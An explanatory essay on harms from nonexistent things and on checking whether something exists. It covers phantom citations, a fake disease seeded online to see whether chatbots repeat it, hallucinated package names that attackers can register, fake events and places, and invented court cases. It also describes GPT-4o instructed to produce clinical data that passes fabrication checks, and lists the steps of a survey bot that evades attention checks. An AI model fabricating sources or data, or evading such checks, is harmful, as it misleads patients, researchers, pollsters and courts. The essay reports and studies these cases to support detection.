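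Nearly 90% of these were conference papers, and most of those appeared in Elsevier's Procedia series. Conference organisers gave authors a template with the made-up article in its reference list. They were supposed to replace the sample text with their own, but some forgot to delete the reference. Fewer than 0.5% of the series' roughly 85,000 papers contained the mistake, but that was enough to give a nonexistent article more citations than most real ones ever get.

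Some authors cited the article in support of particular claims, which carelessness with a template doesn't explain. In a 2019 follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing found that the total had passed 500. She could read 11 of the 19 journal articles that had cited the phantom article in the previous two years, and eight of those used it to support a statement unrelated to scientific writing. The earlier examples included claims about semiconductors, blood pressure and resistance to cancer drugs.

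Harzing suspects numbered references together with faulty software. When a sentence cites its source only by number, neither the author nor the editor has the title in front of them. In six of the eight articles, the invented work was first in the list. If an author left it there by accident, any sentence that cited source number one would point to it.

Probably very few of these authors believed anything false about the article, because they didn't know they had cited it. But someone who found it in Web of Science would have seen an apparently influential work. Zhao and colleagues' audit of hallucinated references might also have missed it, since they accepted any title that several papers had cited. Looking up the article's DOI does expose it. Mindwise's *From how to write to how to cite* reports that the DOI leads only to a "DOI not found" message.

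Harzing and Kroonenberg are almost relieved that the article doesn't exist. If it were real, its authors would have received hundreds of undeserved citations, which could help an academic get a job over a better candidate. This is a good argument that a mistake about a real thing can do more harm than an invention, but it holds only if nobody draws conclusions from the invented article. A nonexistent drug trial with 500 citations would be far more dangerous than 500 mistaken citations to a real essay on writing.

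### A disease that nobody has

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, deliberately created a record for an invented disease. She wanted to show her students how language models could come to present a loosely mentioned condition as an established disease. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, in 2024 her team invented bixonimania, a skin condition supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. They uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. They also mentioned it in blog posts, since models learn from text that automated programs collect from across the web.

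Anyone who read the preprints would have known they were a joke. Osmanovic Thunström lists some of the clues in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author's name meant roughly "the Lying Loser", and he worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. According to the methods section, the paper and its 50 patients were made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

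She had expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out, but chatbots soon began to suggest the disease. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. When a user described pink eyelids, the chatbot would first suggest allergies and conjunctivitis. It would suggest bixonimania only after the user had ruled these out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen.

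According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal. Their paper called bixonimania an emerging condition, and the journal later retracted it. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because the name now appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. She doesn't report comparing chatbots' answers from before and after, but a system that gives more weight to journals would behave this way.

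A handful of pages probably had so much influence because the word was new. A false claim about conjunctivitis competes with thousands of accurate pages, but only the hoaxers had written about bixonimania, so every source described it as real. Publicity about the hoax should have changed this, since a search for the word now finds articles explaining that the disease is fake.

The clues in the preprints didn't reach the people they might have protected. Someone who asks a chatbot about sore eyes gets the name of the disease and its symptoms, but not the preprints' thanks to the Starship Enterprise. Readers of Google's summary about the bees likewise got no hint that the original was an April Fool's story. Osmanovic Thunström had consulted doctors and patients to keep the risk of harm low, and she chose a minor complaint. But the chatbot's answer would still have misled a patient about what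 was wrong with their eyes.

### Software packages that don't exist yet

Programmers build software partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code. They type a package's name, and a program fetches it from a public registry, such as PyPI for the language Python. Language models that write code sometimes include the names of packages that don't exist. These names are plausible for the same reason that invented references are.

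At first this does little harm. The registry has no package with that name, so the installation fails and the programmer finds out immediately. But almost anyone can register an unused name. Someone who learns that models keep inventing a particular name can publish malicious code under it, and the next programmer who follows a model's advice will install that code and see no error.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent the names of software packages. They had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for models with freely available weights. The models invented 205,474 different names.

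An attacker can only exploit a name that models will invent again. Spracklen and colleagues therefore took 500 prompts that had led to invented packages and ran each ten more times. Models repeated 43% of the invented names in all ten runs, while 39% never came up again. The models in the study are old, and newer ones that can search a registry before they answer should do better. The repetition is still useful to know about, because it means a stranger can predict many inventions well enough to register them in advance.

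Once someone has registered the name, the package is real, and a programmer who looks it up in the registry will find it. The programmer is now wrong about who wrote the package and what it does.

### One source that looks like several

People are right to believe something more firmly when several independent sources confirm it. Suppose a lender thinks Carol is equally likely to be real or invented, then learns that she has a credit file, a store card and a phone contract, each ten times as likely to turn up for a real person as for an invented one. If the three are independent, the odds that she exists rise to 1,000 to 1 (10 × 10 × 10). But if a fraudster used the file to get the card and the card to get the contract, the last two add almost nothing, and the odds stay close to 10 to 1.

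The other records are misleading because of the same mistake. Hundreds of citations to the article on scientific writing go back to one example that Elsevier made up. The *Cureus* paper and the chatbots' answers about bixonimania go back to one team in Gothenburg. In these cases, the number of sources shows how far an invention has spread, but people can easily mistake it for confirmation.

How long such a mistake lasts depends on when, if ever, someone needs the real thing. A programmer needs the package immediately, so an unregistered name fails within seconds. A lender needs Carol only when she stops paying, which may take years. A patient with sore eyes may recover without learning that the diagnosis was impossible. People can cite an article without opening it, and the one on scientific writing was still gathering citations two years after newspapers reported that it didn't exist.

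## Who bears the loss when nobody real is misrepresented

People who travel to an event that doesn't exist find out soon after the advertised time, but by then they have already made the journey. On 31 October 2024, thousands of people gathered in central Dublin for a Halloween parade that nobody had organised. A website called My Spirit Halloween had announced it for 7 to 9 pm, on a route from Parnell Street to Christchurch Cathedral. The Independent reports that the listing ranked on Google and that the crowd left space along the road for the procession. According to Euronews (2024), the police asked everyone online to disperse safely, and two tram lines were out of service for half an hour.

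The listing was plausible because most of it had once been true. It named Macnas, a real performing arts group that had staged Halloween parades in Dublin since 2013, with a break during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group had scheduled nothing for 2024, according to Al Bawaba's *AI hoax makes thousands show up in Dublin for non-existent Halloween event* (2024). The website's owner told the BBC that a content writer had used details of an earlier parade by mistake. If so, the listing passes the intent test, but the people in the street still wasted their evening, as did some of the tram passengers, who may never have heard of the parade.

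Chatbots have since misled people in the same way. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026), thousands of tourists went to Jurilovca after ChatGPT and other AI systems confirmed that the Borșului Lipovenesc Festival was taking place, although nobody had organised it that year.

### Travellers to invented places

The Dublin and Jurilovca events had real predecessors, but the Weldborough Hot Springs in Tasmania never existed. A website called Tasmania Tours used AI to produce an article about them, with a picture, and published it in July 2025. The article ranked the springs among the seven best in Tasmania for 2026, according to Ynetnews' *Tourists traveled to paradise hot springs in Tasmania*. Weldborough's river is so cold that people prospecting there for tin and sapphires wear wetsuits.

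The town is hard to reach, and Travel Tomorrow reports that visitors grew angrier. Kristy Probert, who owns the local hotel, had to disappoint "droves" of them. She was the person they could find, although she hadn't believed in the springs or written about them.

Two tourists in Peru spent $160 trying to reach the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which AI had made up, according to LADbible's *Warning issued after tourists keep turning up at landmark that doesn't exist*. They planned to hike there through the mountains without a guide, which could have put them in danger. In Malaysia, an elderly couple travelled for six hours to ride a cable car that existed only in an AI-generated video, according to the OECD's *Elderly Couple Misled by AI-Generated Video Travels for Non-Existent Cable Car Ride* (2025).

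Journalists report these stories partly because they are odd, so the stories don't show how common such cases are. Most of the losses were also small. But all of these people would have a case under the reliance test, while almost none would under the real-target test.

### Invented patients and an invented laboratory

Invented data can do more damage, because one dataset may influence decisions about thousands of people. In 2023 Andrea Taloni, Giuseppe Giannaccare and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to make up the results of a clinical trial comparing two eye operations. The invented patients did better with one of them. In a real trial of 77 people, the two operations had produced similar results for up to two years, according to the Brazilian magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*. The journal *Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the invented data,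 and they found inconsistencies only after a thorough check.

In a follow-up, Taloni and Coco, with seven colleagues, tested whether a forger could remove such inconsistencies. They had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets and ran 304 statistical tests on them, 103 of which (33.9%) showed signs of fabrication. Some patients' names didn't match their sex, some ages were wrong, and some first appointments fell on weekends. The researchers then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions for avoiding these flaws. In the next 12 datasets, only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) showed signs of fabrication, and four datasets passed as authentic. A list of warning signs therefore helps forgers too, as it did with fake reviews.

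No patient had the wrong operation because of these datasets, since the researchers published them as a warning. But an economics paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did influence people. He posted it in November 2024 and reported that the 1,018 scientists he studied at a large, unnamed American company discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents after the company introduced an AI tool for designing materials. Witnesses cited the paper in Congress that month, and *Nature* highlighted it soon afterwards.

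In *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who had championed the paper, said they were speaking publicly because it was already affecting discussions and projections about AI and science. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists, among the documents connected with the case, a March 2025 Congressional Research Service report on how generative AI is changing work.

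Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the whole study. He told other students that the data was real and that he had faked only the agreement allowing him to use it. MIT has not published its findings, citing privacy. But Corning and 3M, two of the few American companies large enough to be the company he described, deny running the experiment or giving him data.

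If the laboratory did not exist, the paper misrepresented no company's employees, but it harmed the people who used its figures and also other students. Dugan and Lahart report that MIT's economists have discussed examining graduate students' raw data, and that students now go out of their way to show that their work is genuine. Honest reviewers similarly lose credibility when fake reviews are common.

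### Invented survey respondents

A researcher who collects honest data can still end up with invented people in it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that fills in online surveys while posing as a person. It works roughly as follows:

1. The program draws a random age, sex, education, income and home state for an invented respondent.
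2. It extracts each question from the web page and passes it to a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, along with the respondent's details and earlier answers.
3. The model chooses an answer that fits.
4. The program waits as long as a person would take to read the question, moves the mouse, and types any written answer one key at a time, with typing errors and corrections.

One invented respondent, an 88-year-old grandmother, reported having children but said she spent no time at their sports events because they were grown up.

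Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch bots and careless people. Westwood's program answered 20 of these checks as each of 300 invented respondents and made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that would have exposed it because they are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

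People who rely on close polls could lose the most. Westwood looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. A one-point lead in a poll of that size is 16 people, so 17 invented respondents who all back the other candidate would reverse it. He calculated that between 10 and 52 invented respondents would be enough to change who was ahead across the seven polls.

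A program that passes attention checks may still be unable to get into a poll. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that the better survey companies track each account's history and devices, and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys. The objection is sound, although one of the five authors works for such a company, Prolific, and another used to advise it. Westwood himself says that pollsters who contact people through random phone numbers or addresses are probably immune.

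In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) estimated how often AI agents answer online surveys. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept five that people rarely failed but AI agents often did. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been real people pasting in text from elsewhere, so these figures aren't a count of invented respondents.

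The suspect responses did change a result. Zhang and colleagues asked all participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 among people on the Mechanical Turk service and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

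One AI agent evaded every test it faced, because its designer knew the tests in advance. It cost $6.23 per response to run and the survey paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to earn money. Cost is less of a deterrent in political polls, because someone who wants to change the result doesn't need to make a profit. Faking 52 responses would cost about $324, although the attacker would also need accounts that the survey company trusted.

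### Lawyers and judges who have to check

Invented court cases cost people money even when nobody believes in them. When a lawyer cites an earlier decision, the other side has to read it and reply. If they can't find it, they may have searched the wrong database, so they have to keep looking before they accuse the lawyer of inventing it. Their client usually pays for the time.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyers cited several decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find them. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 fine and ordered the lawyers to write to each real judge named as an author of the fake opinions. In a post about the growing number of such cases, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) said he had been naive to expect the publicity to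 stop other lawyers from making the same mistake.

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases. It contained 206 in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the database omits inventions that nobody noticed. Some of the growth may come from judges and lawyers checking more carefully.

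Courts increasingly make lawyers who file false citations pay for the work of checking them. In one New York case, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. An Ontario lawyer had to pay the province's law society $31,150 in June 2026. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called that the highest such figure in Canada. In Delaware, the court discovered the fake authorities itself and imposed $3,000 in sanctions, but such a fine doesn't reimburse taxpayers for the judge's time.

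Clients may suffer too, although Charlotin told AFP (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026) that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right about the law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a client's murder conviction included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. A convicted person with one good argument needs the judges to trust the rest of the appeal.

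The reliance test handles these cases badly because it counts only harm to people who acted on a false belief. It leaves out the opposing lawyers, who spent time checking the citation because they doubted it, and anyone else who spent time or money to avoid being fooled.

### Real people at the edge of an invention

Fabrications often involve real people. AFP reports that Judge Linda Kevins of New York listed the victims of fake citations in a January 2026 ruling: the opposing party and the court, which lose time and money, and the judges whose reputations may suffer because the fake opinions carry their names.

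Scholars face a similar problem. The Cleveland Clinic describes how one of its doctors, Dr Hua, searched for an article that ChatGPT had cited and found it didn't exist. The reference named a well-known journal and respected authors, including, to Hua's surprise, members of the clinic's own eye institute. The people named could lose some standing if colleagues believed they had written a weak paper, or gain some they hadn't earned.

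The child whose Social Security number a fraudster borrows for Carol Whitford may lose more than any of them.

The real-target test would catch the three examples above because each borrows a real person's name or number, and a defender could argue that it catches most serious inventions for the same reason. But most of the loss usually falls on someone other than that person. If ChatGPT had also invented the judges in *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers would have spent just as long looking for the decisions. A lender who gives Carol $10,000 loses the same amount whether her number belongs to a child or to nobody.

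### The missing complainant

The owner of the website that listed the Dublin parade complained afterwards that "No one in Ireland informed us" it wasn't happening. The Irish Post reports that he told the BBC he would have removed the listing if someone had told him before the evening. This is a poor excuse, since he could have asked Macnas, but the difficulty is real because people don't normally announce events they aren't planning.

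If a seller signs a review with Ellen Marsh's name and she sees it, she knows straight away that it is false and has a good reason to complain. Carol is invented, so there is no real Carol to recognize her review as false, and it stays up until a buyer becomes suspicious or somebody audits the site.

In June 2025 the technology site WinBuzzer published invented quotations from Corynne McSherry and Eva Galperin, who work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. Both could say at once that they had never written the articles the site linked to. When EFF contacted the site's founder, he admitted that the quotations were fake and apologised. At about the same time, *Wired* and *Business Insider* had to remove articles by a freelance journalist. The trade publication *Press Gazette* had found that most of the stories named people whose details it couldn't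 verify online. If those people were invented, none of them could have complained to the editor, so it took another journalist's suspicion to expose the articles.

But another of EFF's examples doesn't fit the argument so well. In June 2025 the *Arabian Post* quoted a privacy advocate called Linh Nguyen, supposedly of EFF. Nobody there remembered her, and they couldn't find anyone of that name in the field. As her supposed employer, EFF could still complain, and the newspaper removed the article after EFF alerted an editor. If the newspaper had called her an independent privacy advocate, EFF would have had no reason to look for her.

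Real people may also fail to notice a falsehood about them or fail to get it corrected. A five-year-old whose identity is misused doesn't check credit files. WinBuzzer repeated the quotation it had attributed to McSherry in July and again in August, and two other outlets didn't answer EFF's messages about fake quotations. So exposure depends on whether somebody can recognise the falsehood and has a reason to look for it. An impersonated person often meets both conditions, but other people sometimes do too.

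The MIT paper shows how this can happen without a complainant. Its laboratory was anonymous, so no company could easily deny that the laboratory was its own. But Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, and he wondered why either would keep such a valuable tool secret. On 5 January 2025, about two months after the paper appeared, he emailed Acemoglu and Autor with his doubts.

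A real company, Corning, did complain later that month, but about a web address. It asked the World Intellectual Property Organization to take corningresearch.com away from whoever had registered it, apparently Toner-Rodgers, and the organisation transferred it to Corning. Despite both warnings, MIT didn't publicly disown the paper until 16 May. The Congressional Research Service report that Stanford lists came out on 27 March, while MIT's review was still confidential.

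The attention the study received probably helped expose it. In The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a materials scientist points out that its results were suspiciously tidy and that few companies study such a wide range of materials. The post argues that the paper would have passed peer review if it had attracted less attention, because an economics journal's reviewers might not have noticed these problems. An equally false paper with only a dozen readers could have gone undetected for much longer.

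### When nonexistence makes exposure easier

An invention can be easier to expose than a lie about something real. If a lawyer misdescribes a real court decision, the other side has to read it and argue about what it means, whereas a careful search can show that a decision doesn't exist. The other side also has a strong reason to search, because exposing a fake may win them the case, while reviewers of scientific papers have no such incentive.

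A date and a place also make an invention easier to expose. At seven o'clock, any of the thousands of people waiting in Dublin could tell that there was no parade, but they had all made the journey by then. The hot springs misled visitors a few at a time, so the first ones could have spared the rest the trip. If one visitor in 50 reports an invented attraction to someone who can take the listing down, about 50 people on average will make a wasted trip before it disappears. The same rate of reporting would not have spared anyone the trip to the parade.

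The springs seem to have fooled far more than 50 people. Ynetnews reports hundreds of tourists, and Saueurs (2026) covered the story in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* six months after the article appeared. One likely reason is that disappointed visitors went to Probert's hotel, and she didn't run the website.

Invented survey respondents may be the hardest of these inventions to expose by accident. Nobody travels to meet them, no opposing lawyer looks them up, and the researcher needs nothing more from them once they have answered. The researcher then averages their answers, and a two-point error in a poll looks like ordinary sampling error.

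## Checking whether something exists

Many of the people in these cases could first have done an existence check, which means looking something up in a record to find out whether it exists. The doctor could have searched a register of clinical trials for the Harlow trial, and a traveller could have rung the hotel in Weldborough before setting out for the hot springs. A successful search usually settles the matter. If the search fails, the doctor still has to judge, from how complete the register is, whether nobody ran the trial or the register left it out.

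### Closed and open worlds

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes two ways to treat a missing database entry. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that doesn't follow from the database is treated as false. In Reiter's example, an airline's database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, so he concludes that the flight doesn't connect those cities. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry would leave the question open.

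The two assumptions can give different answers. In another of Reiter's examples, a database lists four teachers and the students they teach. Two of the teachers teach student B. If someone asks who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is the other two. The open-world answer is nobody, because no entry states that those two don't teach B. Entering all the negative facts would solve the problem, but even this tiny database would need eight, compared with four positive ones. An airline would have to list every pair of cities that each flight does not connect.

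Reiter points out that the closed-world shortcut "presumes total knowledge about the domain". An airline has that knowledge about its flights because it decides which ones to run. Anyone who compiles an index of scientific articles has to find articles that other people publish, and will miss some.

Database designers can also treat one part of a database as complete and the rest as open, which is often the best approach for references. No index covers all of science, but a conference has a complete list of the papers in its proceedings. If a reference places a paper in those proceedings but the list doesn't include it, the reference is wrong.

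### How much a failed search shows

Suppose that a share p of items are invented, that a registry holds a share r of the real ones, and that a search never finds an invented one. The unfound items are then all the inventions, plus the real items that the registry lacks. The chance that an unfound item is invented is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r))

If 0.3% of references are invented, a rate close to what Zhao and colleagues estimated for recent papers on arXiv and PubMed Central, then a set of 100,000 contains 300 inventions. If the registry holds 99% of real works, a search will fail for those 300 and for 997 real works. Only 23% of the unfound references are invented, so a reader who assumed they all were would reject more than three real works for every invention. If the registry holds 99.9% of real works, 75% of the unfound references are invented.

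| Share of items invented | Registry holds 90% of real items | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 23% | 75% |
| 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |

The last row roughly describes someone checking references straight from an older chatbot, since GPT-4o invented a fifth of its citations in the test on mental disorders. A failed search is much stronger evidence of fabrication for those references than for references in a published paper. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) is consistent with this, as a second model with web search rechecked 75 citations that the audit's software had classed as hallucinated and found that only eight were real.

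r depends on the search as well as the registry, because software can misread a reference to a work that the registry holds. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* classed 939 citations as phantoms, none of which turned out to be fabricated. The corrected version automatically confirmed 652 of them as real works. Another 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists and were probably pieces of tables and captions. The original software had often joined a DOI to the web address printed after it, looked up the combined string, and recorded the failure as a hallucination. The corrected audit has separate categories for "not found" and "not checked", so a failed lookup no longer counts against a reference.

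### Which registries are complete

| What to check | Best record | What a failed search shows |
|---|---|---|
| Public software package | The registry that programmers install it from | Almost conclusive |
| DOI | The DOI system | Almost conclusive about the DOI, but not about the article |
| Court decision | The court's own records | Strong, but a failed search of one legal database is weaker |
| Social Security number with a name and birth date | The Social Security Administration's records | Strong, apart from errors and changes of name |
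| Person | No complete public list | Very little |
| Local event | The organiser | Strong if the organiser denies it, but a failed web search shows little |

A registry is most complete when things must be listed in it to exist or to work. A programmer can't install a public package that isn't in the registry, so if a name is missing, no public package has that name, at least until somebody registers it.

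DOIs are similar, but authors also copy them wrongly. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found 41 real works with a faulty identifier, and 30 of those identifiers led to a different work. The publisher ACM also displays identifiers that look like DOIs but aren't registered, so they never work. A broken DOI is therefore a reason to search for the title, but it doesn't prove the article is invented.

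Web addresses are even weaker evidence, because pages disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. It uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate addresses that once worked from addresses that never existed. The archive has gaps, but a saved copy proves that a page was once there.

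The complete record of Social Security numbers isn't public, but American lenders can check details against it through eCBSV, the electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification service, which the Social Security Administration launched in 2020. With the applicant's consent, the lender submits a name, a date of birth and a number, and learns whether the three match the agency's records. If a fraudster has given Carol Whitford a real child's number, the check fails because the number exists but isn't recorded with her name and date of birth. The service can't show that the applicant is the person described, so someone who has stolen all three details from one victim will pass. An honest applicant may fail if she changed her name when she married and didn't tell the agency.

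The man buying a dehumidifier has no such service. Suppose that 10% of reviewers are invented and that a web search would find 60% of the real ones. If he searches for Carol and finds nothing, the chance that she is invented rises only from 10% to 22%.

Sometimes a person can get a better answer about whether something exists by asking whoever controls it. Macnas knew it had no parade scheduled in Dublin, just as an airline knows which flights it doesn't run.

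### From suspicious references to confirmed inventions

*Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of computing education research, shows how much checking it can take to confirm that a reference was invented. The audit first compared 113,588 references from papers published since 2021 with the records of ACM, which publishes the proceedings of many of the field's conferences. Nearly two thirds had no match, but this was very weak evidence that they were invented, because researchers also cite books, websites and other publishers' journals.

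The audit therefore looked at references to work that should appear in ACM's records or another index. The researchers found 904 unmatched references that appeared to cite a computing education conference or journal, and a search of Semantic Scholar found no matching title for 239 of them. They added 225 references whose titles matched an ACM record but whose authors didn't. They then searched for all 464 by hand, and a second person checked those for which they had found no credible record.

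They confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, about one in 15 candidates. They counted a reference only if repeated searches failed to find it and it contained demonstrably false details, such as a page number on which no paper in the proceedings begins. The 30 are therefore a minimum, and a few of the other 434 candidates may also have been invented.

Sakai and colleagues used a similar approach on a larger scale, with 741,656 references from 17,842 papers at computational linguistics conferences:

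1. Their software extracted the references and kept those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's main conferences, which have good public records.
2. It compared each title with the titles in those records and two wider databases. It measured similarity as one minus the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, divided by the length of the longer title.
3. It flagged a reference if no title scored at least 0.9.
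4. The researchers checked the flagged references by hand, and moved on to the next paper as soon as they had confirmed one invention.

The software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers confirmed a hallucinated reference in 295 of those papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
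| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 (77%) |

A single flag was usually a false alarm, but four or more usually meant something was wrong. Sakai and colleagues explain that software errors rarely occur several times in one paper. But a careless author may well cite several invented sources. In the formula, p is higher for a paper with several flags, so each failed search counts for more.

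They also found an exception to the formula's assumption that a search never finds an invented item. Google Scholar had an entry for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from a 2024 conference. The conference published no such paper, and the researchers found nothing similar elsewhere. At least two papers cite it, perhaps because their writers found the entry in Google Scholar and reasonably assumed it was real.

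### Real titles with false authors

A title search also misses references that combine a real title with false authors. Of the 30 hallucinated references in *Testing Our Foundations*, 13 seemed to be wholly invented. The other 17 had real titles but at least some false authors. Zhao and colleagues counted only nonexistent titles, so their method would have missed all 17.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* calls such mixtures chimeric references. Nine of its 13 fabricated references were chimeric, and two of those carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. One cited the real paper Self-Refine, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who looked up the number would have found a real paper with almost the same title, and might not have checked further.

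Comparing the authors as well as the title can catch some of these, but produces many false alarms. The re-audit's second search found 67 references with a familiar title and different authors, only four of which were fabricated. In *Testing Our Foundations*, the most common author error was leaving out an author, which people often do by accident. Some apparent errors weren't in the papers. One printed reference correctly named Chesñevar, but ACM's records had changed the name to "Ches nevar".

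The harm a chimeric reference does depends on which part is false. If only the authors' names are wrong, readers can still find the article and judge the evidence, and the harm falls mainly on the researchers who lose credit. A false title can mislead readers about the evidence itself. One survey cited a paper called ContrastiveMix as a study of spoken language understanding, which would have led readers to believe in a study that nobody had done. The real ContrastiveMix is about searching for information across languages.

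### How well automatic checkers work

Several programs now check reference lists. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had a serious problem, such as a nonexistent source, the wrong authors or a false DOI. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models, the detector GPTZero and its own checker on 2,889 real references and 467 false ones. The false ones included real works with wrong details.

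| Checker | Tested by | Real references wrongly flagged | Bad references missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 48% | 6% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 28% | 45% |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 39% | 12% |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 75% | 27% |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 51% | 3% |
| GPTZero | Shi and colleagues | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | Shi and colleagues | 48% | 22% |
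| Gemini 3 Pro | Shi and colleagues | 14% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shi and colleagues | 26% | 25% |
| CiteAudit | Shi and colleagues | 5% | 5% |

At these rates, an author with 40 genuine references could expect each of the five programs in Badalova and Mayr's test to flag between 11 and 30 of them. Their sample came from only three documents, so the percentages are uncertain. CiteAudit did far better, but its own developers tested it. Even at CiteAudit's error rates, only about one flag in 19 would be correct if 0.3% of references were bad.

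Messy references seem to cause much of the trouble. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in a cleaner test set they had prepared, but nearly half of the real references they had collected from actual manuscripts. They also noticed that commercial models didn't reliably search when told to, and that it was hard to tell where the models' evidence came from.

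Searching helps. In *CiteCheck*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) had models classify physics references as correct, real but with altered details, or invented. A model without web access can judge only from memory and from how plausible a reference looks.

| | Accuracy without web search | Accuracy with web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1% | 81.6% |
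| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 78.7% |

Khajavi and colleagues' own system first finds the closest real work in scholarly databases and then has a model compare the two. It was right 88.9% of the time. It identified nearly all the wholly invented references but had more trouble with altered details, as did the other models. The test used artificial errors in a field where most papers are on arXiv, so it was probably easier than checking a history paper. Newer models may do better than any of those tested.

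*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) reports that its checker caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from papers that conferences had rejected. That set contained no real references, so it couldn't show how often the checker mistakes real references for fake ones. The checker was also right about 97.1% of a separate, artificial set that included real references. The paper's most useful idea may be a middle category for references that the checker can't confirm or refute, such as a blog post or a reference that lists an author under a nickname. Many other checkers have to call such references either real or fake.

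### Accusing an author of inventing a real source

A false alarm can be serious for the author. Li and colleagues took 807 of their fabricated references from 647 papers that the organisers of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had rejected without review. ICLR has hired GPTZero to check future submissions, according to the company's head, Edward Tian (Fortune, 2026). GPTZero wrongly flagged 47% of real references in a test by Shi and colleagues. They were comparing it with their own product, but a flag with anything like that error rate is not grounds for rejecting a paper.

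Authors who cite obscure work are most at risk. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, a manual review found 19 real works that were missing from the indexes searched automatically. Workshop papers, theses and technical reports are often missing from such indexes. Four other references stayed unresolved after a manual search. These were all in surveys of language models, whose authors mostly cite recent papers that are available online. A historian who cites a parish newsletter from 1962 would be at much greater risk.

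When a search fails, the fairest response is to ask the author for the source. An author who has read an obscure report can usually send a copy or say which library holds it, but neither is possible if a chatbot invented the reference. A determined fraudster could forge a report, but few careless authors would.

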